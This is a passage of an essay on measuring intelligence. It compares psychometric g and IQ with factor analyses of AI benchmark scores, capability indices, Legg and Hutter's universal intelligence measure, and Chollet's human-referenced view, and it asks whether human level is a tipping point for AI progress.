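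Some arithmetic supports Shalizi. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of their variance as possible, called the "first component". If *K* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component accounts for a share of (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. For six tests that correlate at 0.6, this is 4/6, or 67%. The percentage restates the average correlation, adjusted for the number of tests. Even four completely unrelated tests would give 25%.

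He is right about what factor analysis can prove, but *g* is still useful. The correlations could have been zero or negative, so it is a fact about people that they are positive. *g* also predicts health, success in education and performance at work. These predictions make it a useful summary of a person, but they don't show what *g* is, because a sum of Thomson's bonds might predict the same things equally well.

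In *Frames of Mind* (1983), Howard Gardner argued instead that people have several separate intelligences, including linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily ones, as well as an understanding of oneself and of others. Psychometricians reply that if these abilities were separate, they would not correlate as they do. In Spearman's small table, music correlates at 0.51 with maths and 0.63 with classics. The reply has less force for bodily skill and self-knowledge, which ordinary test batteries hardly cover. Many psychometricians would class these as talents or traits rather than intelligence, so their defence of *g* depends partly on what they choose to test.

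The usual compromise is to arrange abilities in a hierarchy. In his survey of factor-analytic studies, John Carroll placed *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. On this view, there are several abilities, as Gardner argued, but he was wrong that they are unrelated.

### IQ as a rank among people

An IQ score is in effect a rank, because it only places a person relative to a reference group. Someone who outscores 84% of the group gets 115, and someone who outscores about 98% gets 130, whatever their raw scores were.

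Such a scale can't measure ability above that of the highest-scoring person. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 300 would be a rank of one in 10<sup>40</sup>, which is more people than will ever exist. So a machine that outscores everyone has no definite IQ, and two such machines could differ greatly in ability without the scale showing it.

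We can still give a weaker machine an IQ test and find which human percentile its raw score matches. But a short test is informative about a person because people who do well on it tend to do well at other things, and we can't assume the same of machines. For example, a calculator's perfect arithmetic is no evidence that it has a good vocabulary.

An AI system's training data may also include the test questions, or ones very like them. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that a test score always combines a system's capacity with its exposure to the material. A system may score low only because its training left out the subject, or high only because its training included the test. Exposure affects human scores too, but testers can usually find out what people have studied. The companies that train the leading models rarely publish their training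 data.

### The general factor among AI models

Researchers can look for correlations among machines rather than rely on those found in people, by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) as tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 language models and 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Yet Krakauer reports that they preferred the term "artificial general achievement". The results looked to them like acquired knowledge, and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

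Studies of newer models find a factor at least as strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzes the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. A single factor accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used the same company's leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. It had complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 "configurations", each a model at one setting of how much it reasons before it answers. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, for which the formula above gives 81%, so here too the first component's share adds little information beyond the average correlation. By the bell-curve arithmetic, roughly one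 configuration in five would still be above average on one benchmark and below average on another.

Zhu set his hypotheses before the analysis and reported the two that failed. In one of these, he predicted that four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work and the use of software tools, would form a separate factor, but they did not meet the criterion he had chosen in advance.

The number of factors a study finds depends a good deal on such rules. Zhu reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, and that Maimon and colleagues found eight with 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Maimon's group used a rule that tends to keep more factors than Zhu's, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same shape would produce. Researchers can therefore find one ability or eight in rather similar correlations.

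### Size and release date

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Scores on AI benchmarks could correlate for a similar reason. Each year AI companies have trained larger models on more text with better methods, so later models tend to beat earlier ones at nearly everything. Scores in mathematics and programming would then rise together even if the two abilities were largely separate inside a model.

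Researchers can check this by removing the part of each score that a model's size or release date predicts and repeating the analysis on what is left. Kearns (2025) did this for size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using models from a public leaderboard and 19 reasoning tasks. Krakauer and Zhu did it for release date.

| Study | What it measured | Before | After |
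|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns (size) | Average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer (date) | First component's share of total variance, 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu (date) | First factor's share of common variance, 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The last two rows are not directly comparable, because common variance includes only what the benchmarks share, while total variance also includes what is specific to each one. In all three rows, something general remains after the adjustment. Zhu's drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When he kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was larger, at 24 points.

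Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflects the size of the AI models. In his own data, an ordinary factor analysis gives one factor with 72% of the common variance, and larger models score higher on it. He then fits a statistical model that accounts for size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases. This analysis finds two large factors, with 41% and 36%, instead of one dominant factor.

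This is weaker evidence for his view than it looks, because another analysis in the thesis, which uses the S-shaped curve but leaves size out, yields nearly the same factors, with shares of 41% and 37%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up mainly because Kearns rescaled the scores, which suggests that even the number of abilities found can depend on how the tests are scored. Zhu also tried an S-shaped rescaling, but in his data the first factor's share rose to 91.8%.

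Whether to remove the effect of date is also debatable. Zhu points out that newer models are better, so the adjustment also removes genuine progress. Someone choosing between two models released in the same month needs the adjusted figure. But the tipping-point claim is about progress over the years, so it matters that scores on very different benchmarks have risen together.

But this doesn't explain why the scores rose together. Krakauer lists several ways models differ from a sample of people. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train most of them on overlapping collections of internet text, and work to raise scores on benchmarks they already know. If a company improves its model's mathematics and programming in the same year, using separate teams and data, the two scores will correlate even though no single ability produced both gains. That is closer to Thomson's picture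 than to Spearman's. The same scores would also appear if bigger models simply reasoned better about everything, and correlations alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute argues that the general factor among models rose and then fell. He collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from 2019 to 2025, and divided the models into four periods. For each period, he calculated how much of the variance the first component captured on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

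| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Reasoning models appeared in the last period. These models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer interprets the results to mean that companies had all been improving their models in the same way, by making them larger and using more data, and then began to specialise.

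The fall from 92% to 64% is the paper's most striking result, but it has the weakest support. It compares eight models with four, and Krakauer acknowledges that four models on four benchmarks are too few for any test of significance. Models in the last period were also close to full marks on some of the older benchmarks. When every model scores between 90% and 97%, much of the remaining variation is chance, so correlations shrink even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before. When Krakauer adds the models one by one and analyses them all together, the share stays above 90% throughout.

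He has somewhat better evidence for a smaller fall. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each period. The first component passed a test against random data in both periods, and no second component passed in any of his analyses.

Krakauer's data are thin, and he calls his results provisional. Only 42% of the cells in his table of models and benchmarks contain a score, and he accepts a correlation between two benchmarks if as few as five models have taken both. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.42, the lowest he found among eight benchmarks, would be compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.95. The larger samples of Zhu and of Haznitrama and colleagues include many reasoning models, and a single factor still dominates in both, so specialisation may have weakened the correlations but has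 not eliminated them.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

If one factor captures most of the differences between models, a single score could summarise them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes something close to such a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch can't just average benchmark results, because old tests are too easy for new models and old models would score almost nothing on new tests.

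The index uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on one scale with the help of 38 benchmarks. Each model gets a number *C* for its capability. Each benchmark gets a number *D* for its difficulty and another, *a*, for how steeply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is then

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, with scores levelling off towards 0% for much weaker models and 100% for much stronger ones. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results. The formula comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who took different exams.

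Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 2, and *a* is 1 for both. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one, and both results put its capability at 2. The newest model has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 88%, which puts its capability at 4. The oldest and newest models never took the same test, but they can be placed on the same scale because the middle model took both benchmarks.

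The result is at best an interval scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same. Equal steps have a meaning only because the curve in the formula makes each extra point multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. We could stretch the top of the capability scale, change the curve to match, and fit the scores exactly as well.

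The method also assumes that there is only one capability. If a fourth model scored 73% on both benchmarks, its easy score would imply a capability of 1 and its hard score a capability of 3. The computer would fit a value between the two, and the published number would not show that this value overstates how well the model does on the easy benchmark and understates how well it does on the hard one.

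How much this matters in practice depends on how many models are like the fourth one. A test by Zhu bears on this, though it used a plain average of benchmarks instead of Epoch's index. Zhu hid the results of one economic benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Three factors did slightly better, at 81%.

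The improvement was unlikely to be due to chance, but it depended on the prediction method, and the single average predicted better with methods based on decision trees. The eleven predictors also included the other economic benchmarks, so this didn't test whether academic questions alone can forecast performance at paid work. Comparing models by a single score loses some information, but not much.

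### Uneven models, and where people would stand

A model can score higher on problems that most people can't solve than on tasks that people can. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 43 extremely hard mathematics problems that most people could not begin to solve, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In the same month it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out by trial and error. People can solve all of these environments, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

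The second score came from the foundation's Standard harness (a harness is the software that connects a model to the test). On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what information the model keeps available during a long task. So the gap between Astra's performance in mathematics and in unfamiliar games is either large or very small, depending on which software we count as part of Astra.

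The foundation considers the Standard figure the fair one for comparing companies' models, because every model runs with the same software. Krakauer would see merit in the other figure, since he says that testing a model without its tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. Both figures are reasonable, but they measure different things, and neither measures the model's ability alone.

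A strong general factor among models is compatible with a very uneven profile in each of them. Here are three imaginary models and a person:

| | Mathematics | Unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 25 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 45 |
| Person | 30 | 100 |

Among the models, the two scores correlate perfectly, and one factor accounts for all the variance. Yet every model is much better at mathematics than at games. If we add the person to the sample, the correlation drops from 1 to 0.02. The person's mathematics score falls between those of Model 1 and Model 2, while their games score is far above Model 3's. So the models can be ranked on a single scale, but no point on that scale corresponds to human level.

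The choice of tests has a similar effect to the choice of test-takers. Zhu's main analysis includes no benchmark with images, because too few models had taken the one available. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 a version of Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test that involves completing a pattern of shapes. When the patterns were presented as pictures, the models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their averages on ordinary benchmarks. Ten models is a very small sample, but a collection with more such tests would probably have a weaker general factor.

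Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, also found that earlier versions of ARC-AGI ranked models differently from LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. They argue that a system can perform well on a wide range of tasks without a single underlying intelligence, and that two systems with the same average score may fail on different tasks, one on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. The general factor doesn't refute their argument, since training on many tasks at once could produce both the wide range of abilities and the correlations between test scores.

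A method like Epoch's gives each benchmark one difficulty, so it could put people and models on the same scale only if they took the same benchmarks and found roughly the same things hard. Haznitrama and colleagues found that people and models often differ in what they find hard. In one of their tests, the player opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens, and does best by not reopening boxes already known to be empty. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had such a record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard version with images. GPT-5's score on one version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words, although the description contained no information that wasn't already in the picture.

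People struggled to remember what they had done, while the models struggled to use information that was in front of them. On Raven's matrices, people got about 81% right with pictures and 43 to 44% with symbols in text, while the models did better with text. For eight of the ten models, the difficulty of the different test versions had no correlation or a negative one with their difficulty for people, so some models did relatively better where people did worse. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose pattern of difficulty matched people's about as closely as one person's matched another's. As models improve, they may come to have difficulty with the same things as people, and a common scale may then become easier to defend, but two models and eleven people are weak evidence for this.

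## Can intelligence be measured without humans as the yardstick?

People wrote the benchmarks in all these studies and chose problems that people care about. A scale independent of humans would need another source for its tasks and their weights. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) took both from the theory of computation. They compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

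### Universal intelligence

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess. Almost any puzzle, game or job fits this format. The agent doesn't need language, so the definition covers dogs and programs as well as people.

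An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1 because the definition includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. *E* is the set of all such environments that a computer program can describe. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

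The reason for favouring simple environments is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, the expected answer when an intelligence test asks for the next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. An answer of 58 would be marked wrong, even though the polynomial 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 fits the first four numbers just as well and gives 58 as the fifth.

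Expecting simple patterns can go badly. Suppose someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" You get each note you say yes to, except that saying yes to the thirteenth gets you shot. A person not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by luck. *E* includes this environment too, but its program needs extra bits to encode the exception, so it gets less weight than the same game without the gun.

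Here is a toy example with three environments and invented numbers. The first environment rewards an agent for always pressing the same button, the second for alternating between two buttons, and the third for winning at chess. One agent is a simple learner that repeats whatever was rewarded before. The other is a chess computer that presses buttons at random in the first two environments.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess computer's reward |
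|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alternate | 3 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.325** | **0.188** |

Perfect chess adds only 0.001 to the chess computer's score. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a very basic learning program.

They are much less sure that people would score highly compared with some machine learning algorithms, because the human brain is specialised for input from the human senses. If people scored poorly, a machine could pass the human score on this scale without being any good at designing machines.

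The scale also has a ceiling. The highest score is below 1 and belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. If a machine scores 0.3, then no successor can score four times as high. Growth in intelligence must therefore level off on this scale, even if the machines' power to change the world keeps growing.

### Why nobody can compute the score

Besides the infinite number of environments, the other problem is that *K*, the length of the shortest program that does a job, can't be computed in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we would have to check what every shorter program does, but some programs never stop, and no general method can tell us which. Any program that does the job gives an upper limit for *K*, but a shorter one may exist.

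Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they defined it as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all but had an obvious pattern. In practice, a tester could generate environments from random programs and see how well an agent does in them. Legg and Veness (2011) address this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and concede that building a practical test "is not straightforward".

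The reply is good if there is one definite quantity to estimate, because we can then accept an estimate even though we can't calculate the quantity exactly.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so *K* is always relative to a reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program, which means that changing the reference machine changes every *K* by at most a fixed number of bits. This partly reassured Legg and Hutter, who admitted that a different machine could change how agents rank but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

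But a fixed number of bits can matter a lot, because each bit doubles or halves a weight. Suppose the reference machine in the toy case has the rules of chess built in, so that *K* for chess drops from 10 to 1, while the two button games each need three more bits. The weights become 0.031 and 0.016 for the button games and 0.5 for chess. The learner now scores 0.041 and the chess computer 0.523, although neither agent has changed.

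In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter, who also co-wrote the original definition, proved that this effect has almost no limit. One of their constructions starts from any set of weights and shrinks them all to a thousandth of their size. The remaining 0.999 goes to an environment in which the first action decides everything. One button leads to "heaven", with maximal reward forever, and the other to "hell", with no reward. Every environment still has some weight, so the new weights meet the formal requirements. But any agent scores above 0.999 if it presses the "heaven" button first and below 0.001 if it presses the other.

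They can use similar means to push AIXI's score close to zero, or to raise the score of a do-nothing agent close to the maximum. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

There is no accepted account of which machines are natural. This weakens the defense that nobody would choose a machine as perverse as Leike and Hutter's, though they agree that theirs are unnatural. Researchers have looked for a stable way to weight machines by how easily they can imitate each other, and found that none exists. We could insist on machines with a short translation to some trusted machine, but we would still have to choose the trusted one.

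Their result refutes the claim in *Universal Intelligence* that the measure depends on no subjective criteria. It doesn't show that every comparison between agents depends on which sensible reference machine is used. With any of them, a learner would probably score higher than an agent that acts at random. It is much harder to say whether a person and a language model would rank in the same order with all of them.

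Dropping the weights and asking only whether one agent dominates another doesn't solve the problem either. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes every departure from it. Leike and Hutter use this to prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, not even one that does nothing. As with the squirrel's acorns, the list of abilities is so long that every agent is best at something.

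Some critics object to the weights for a more basic reason. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting those environments.

### Chollet's defence of a human frame

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the search for an absolute scale is a mistake. The No Free Lunch theorem says that any two methods of solving problems do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same, so one method can be better than another only over a limited range of problems. Chollet concludes that we must name the range, and that the tasks relevant to people are the only range we can meaningfully assess at present. He rejects Legg and Hutter's approach by name and says that a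 human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

He does not think human intelligence is universal. He compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so tests of fitness would show a general factor much like *g*. But no amount of fitness would help anyone on the surface of Venus. Our minds have similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. We pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

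Chollet also disputes what we should measure within the chosen range. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test differs from the practice. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can raise it by building in knowledge or adding training data.

His example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess or Dota 2, so a person who plays well must have been good at learning, but a machine that plays well may only have had a lot of practice.

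Suppose a person and a machine start a new game with the same background knowledge. After 10 hours, the person wins 60% of games and the machine 20%. After 10,000 hours, the machine wins 90%. The machine ends up more skilled than the person was after 10 hours, but by Chollet's definition the person is more intelligent, at least for games like this one.

A machine could therefore overtake people in every skill on a list long before it overtook them in intelligence, and anyone who claims there is a tipping point would have to say which of the two matters. Intelligence, in the sense of efficient learning, seems more likely to matter if designers of new machines mostly face problems nobody has seen before, but skill might be enough if companies can generate unlimited practice for design work.

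An obvious complaint is that such tests favour what humans do well. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, compares people who search for intelligence only in areas they understand to a drunkard who looks for his keys under a street light because it is easier to see there. He gives an example, borrowed from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, of something no person could learn. If a surgeon cut the roughly one million fibres of your optic nerve and inserted a device that scrambled their order, always in the same way, your brain would still receive all the same information. But LeCun says it would never learn to see as well as before, even if the surgeon operated in infancy. Our visual system depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. A program that makes no assumption about which pixels are neighbours would learn equally well from scrambled pictures.

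Chollet would accept all this, and Yampolskiy quotes him at length, but they disagree about what follows. Yampolskiy suggests that a combination of the AI programs of 2020 would already beat any individual person when averaged over all possible problems. But under the No Free Lunch theorem, that average is the same for everyone. He replies that a system can avoid the theorem by choosing among many algorithms, but a procedure for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem covers it too. If some problems count more than others, the result depends on how they are weighted, which is the difficulty Legg and Hutter ran into.

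The complaint about bias is correct, but it doesn't supply a neutral alternative. Chollet's conclusion is a little too strong, because a list of tasks drawn up for a stated purpose, such as designing computer chips, can include many that unaided people do very badly.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the same point about relativity formally. He argues that a system is general only relative to a particular mix of tasks and a budget of resources, and he calls "human-level" a "sociological comparison". The dependence on tasks largely follows from his definition of AGI, which is already relative to a mix of tasks. He also proves that a tiny change in the mix can make a system stop counting as AGI, but that can happen with any definition that has a pass mark.

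### How good are the human baselines?

Using humans as the yardstick requires measuring them, and AI researchers have often done this carelessly. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues. The review found widespread problems, including small samples, convenience samples, different sets of questions for people and models, and results with no indication of uncertainty.

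A small sample can by itself make a comparison almost worthless. If 12 out of 20 people pass a test, the share of the population who could pass may be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. A machine that does as well as 60% of the sample might rank well above or below that level in the population. A larger sample narrows the range, but it still won't represent the population if everyone in it is a graduate student.

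*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to state how many people took part in a human comparison, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. It also calls for details of the resources participants could use and how their test differed from the model's. Readers can then tell which people the machine has beaten, although the sample may still be unrepresentative.

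### Levels anchored to the world population

Romero and colleagues' approach falls between Legg and Hutter's universal scale and a comparison with whichever people are available. They keep humans as the reference, but replace the single "human level" with 18 scales, one for each type of task demand. These include logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, attention, knowledge of the natural sciences, modelling other people's minds, and "volume", which reflects how long the task takes. An AI system then gets an ability profile instead of one overall score.

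The level of a task depends on how rare success is. If a share *p* of the world's population would succeed, the level is

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

With *B* = 10, each level up means that a tenth as many people can do the task. A task that everyone can do is at level 0. One that 1 person in 10 can do is at level 1, because −log<sub>10</sub>(0.1) = 1. One that 1 in 100 can do is at level 2, and one that 1 in 1,000 can do is at level 3.

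A language model rates every task from 0 to 5 on each demand, using written criteria. The researchers then check how much rarer success becomes with each step up in rating. The original scales were based on an assumed factor of ten for every demand, but the fitted values vary greatly.

| Demand | Fitted base *B* | How much rarer success becomes after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000 times |
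| Attention | 17 | about 300 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 times |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3 times |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 2.6 times |

Before this correction, a system rated 3 for both volume and comprehension would look equally advanced in both, although people find the upper levels of the volume scale far harder to reach. The correction gives different abilities a common unit, but it doesn't measure how much each ability matters, since a feat of memory and a mathematical discovery can be equally rare. The fits are also loose for some demands, and for modelling other minds the line slopes the wrong way, so tasks with higher ratings seem easier. The researchers blame a shortage of hard examples.

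The human data come from five sources. PISA tests 15-year-olds around the world, and TIMSS tests younger pupils in mathematics and science. ICAR is a free set of reasoning tests taken by large numbers of mostly young people. UK Biobank gave a two-minute reasoning test to more than 168,000 adults, and ReliabilityBench has answers from 189 residents of Britain and the United States. None of these groups resembles humanity as a whole, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate how the world's population would perform. In one case, they tell a model that 19% of the pupils in PISA solved a problem about walking speed, describe the pupils, and ask what percentage of the world's population would solve it.

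To test this method, they gave models the success rate of a subgroup, such as men or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which had already been measured. On ICAR, the models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for simply assuming that the full sample does as well as the subgroup. On PISA, the models' average errors were 9 to 11 points. On TIMSS, they were 12 to 16, compared with about 13 for the simple assumption, so the models added little or nothing there.

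The results for TIMSS also differed between countries. In a group that included the United States, England and Australia, the models' estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the true rates. In another, which included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02. This is a serious weakness in a method for estimating the abilities of the world's population, most of whom don't speak English.

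Nobody has checked the estimates for the world population against a real sample of it. Errors of a few percentage points also matter much more at the top of a logarithmic scale, and claims about superhuman machines depend on those high levels. If the true share of people who can do a task is 50% and a model estimates 53%, the level hardly changes. If the true share is 0.1% and the model estimates 3.1%, the task drops from level 3 to about level 1.5. The models may make smaller errors on very hard tasks, but the published averages don't show whether they do.

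The main finding about AI is that current systems rank higher in knowledge, relative to people, than in other abilities. This is plausible, since they are trained on much of the internet, but there is no published figure for the size of the gap. Romero and colleagues state the finding only briefly, and their tables show how they calibrated the human scales but don't give levels for AI systems.

Like Epoch's index, the approach can cover both people and machines only if they find roughly the same tasks hard. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that models make more mistakes on addition problems and anagrams as these become harder for people. Haznitrama's group found no such agreement for most of the models they tested.

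### Units and thresholds

Romero and colleagues argue that a scale based on people can still be used to compare machines with people, though this may look circular. We could take the average human foot as a unit of length and use it to measure individual feet or anything else, because the choice of unit doesn't limit what we can measure with it.

The analogy is weaker above the human range. We can measure a tower in feet, but neither success rates nor IQ scores can measure ability beyond that of the best person. The rarest possible ability is at level 9.9 when *B* is 10, and a task that nobody can do has no level. To go higher, we have to assume that the written criteria for each level continue in equal steps beyond the best person, and no human data can confirm that.

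Even where the scale works, measuring machines against people doesn't make human level a tipping point. The world population includes babies and people with dementia, so "human level" on this scale can be easier to reach than the level of a healthy, educated adult. This doesn't affect the unit as long as everyone uses the same one, but it would matter a lot to anyone who expected progress to speed up at that point. James Watt's horsepower compared engines with horses, but nothing in particular happens to an engine when its output passes one horsepower. A scale that made no reference to people could still have a tipping point at human level, if the abilities at that point allowed machines to improve themselves faster.

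## Why should human level be special?

Walsh sees no reason to expect such an effect at human level, and he rests his case on the precedents of Copernicus and Darwin.

### What Copernicus and Darwin showed

This argument generalizes from two cases in which people turned out to be less special than they had believed. A fair count would also include facts that suggest people are special, and the physicist David Deutsch lists some in an essay on the Oxford Martin School website (2012). As far as anyone knows, the human brain is the only kind of object that can send itself into space and return unharmed, or cool things to a billionth of a degree above absolute zero. Discoveries about planets and apes have not made these abilities less unusual.

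More cases like those of Copernicus and Darwin wouldn't strengthen the objection much, because "special" means something different in each. Copernicus's discovery was about our location and Darwin's was about our ancestry, whereas the tipping-point claim is about effects. A sphere of pure uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction once it weighs about 52 kilograms. That number doesn't stand out on a list of weights, and physicists could find it only by studying how neutrons behave in uranium. Similarly, we can learn whether a certain level of ability speeds up the design of machines only by studying how people and machines design them.

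Darwin also gives Walsh only limited support. He called the mental difference between people and apes one of degree and not of kind, but he also called it "enormous", in a passage that Penn (2011) quotes in *why are we so odd?*. He thought it would remain immense even if people had improved an ape as much as they have changed the dog from the wolf. A difference of degree can also cross a threshold, as when adding four kilograms to fifty kilograms of uranium brings it to critical mass.

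A better argument for Walsh's conclusion doesn't rely on history. If a tipping point could lie anywhere from a cockroach's intelligence to far above Newton's, it would be a coincidence for it to fall within the human range. If that range covers 5 points on a 100-point scale and every point is equally likely, the probability is 5%.

That figure depends on the scale, since widening the range that humans occupy could turn 5% into 50%. It also rests on the assumption that human level has no connection with the ability to design machines, which is doubtful because people are the first species on earth to build computers. If our ancestors' abilities rose gradually, the first species to reach the level that technology requires would have been only slightly above it at the time. Human level would then be near one threshold for a reason unrelated to self-regard. But that is the threshold for building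 technology at all, and building machines more capable than their builders may take far more ability.

### Relational reasoning as a difference in kind

Some psychologists think Darwin was wrong to call the difference between human and animal minds one of degree. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that only humans can reason about relations between relations. A small child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest doesn't look like a doghouse. Other animals learn relations they can perceive, but on this view they don't think about the roles that things play in those relations. Penn and colleagues trace much of what is distinctive about people, including grammar, logic and theories about hidden causes, to this one ability.

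Much of the dispute is about a test called relational matching-to-sample. An animal that sees two identical items, AA, must choose BB rather than CD. If it sees two different items, EF, it must choose GH rather than JJ. The correct pair shares no item with the sample, so an animal that succeeds seems to understand sameness.

According to Penn and colleagues, the animal could pass more easily by judging how much variety each display contains and choosing the one with a similar amount. Entropy measures variety, and for *n* different items it is log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits and two different icons have 1 bit, while identical icons have none, however many there are. An animal that relies on variety should therefore do worse with two icons than with sixteen, but only when the icons differ.

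Fagot and colleagues found this pattern in two baboons. When they cut the sample from sixteen icons to two, the baboons fell to chance on the "different" trials but did as well as before on the "same" trials. The change hardly affected the performance of two people.

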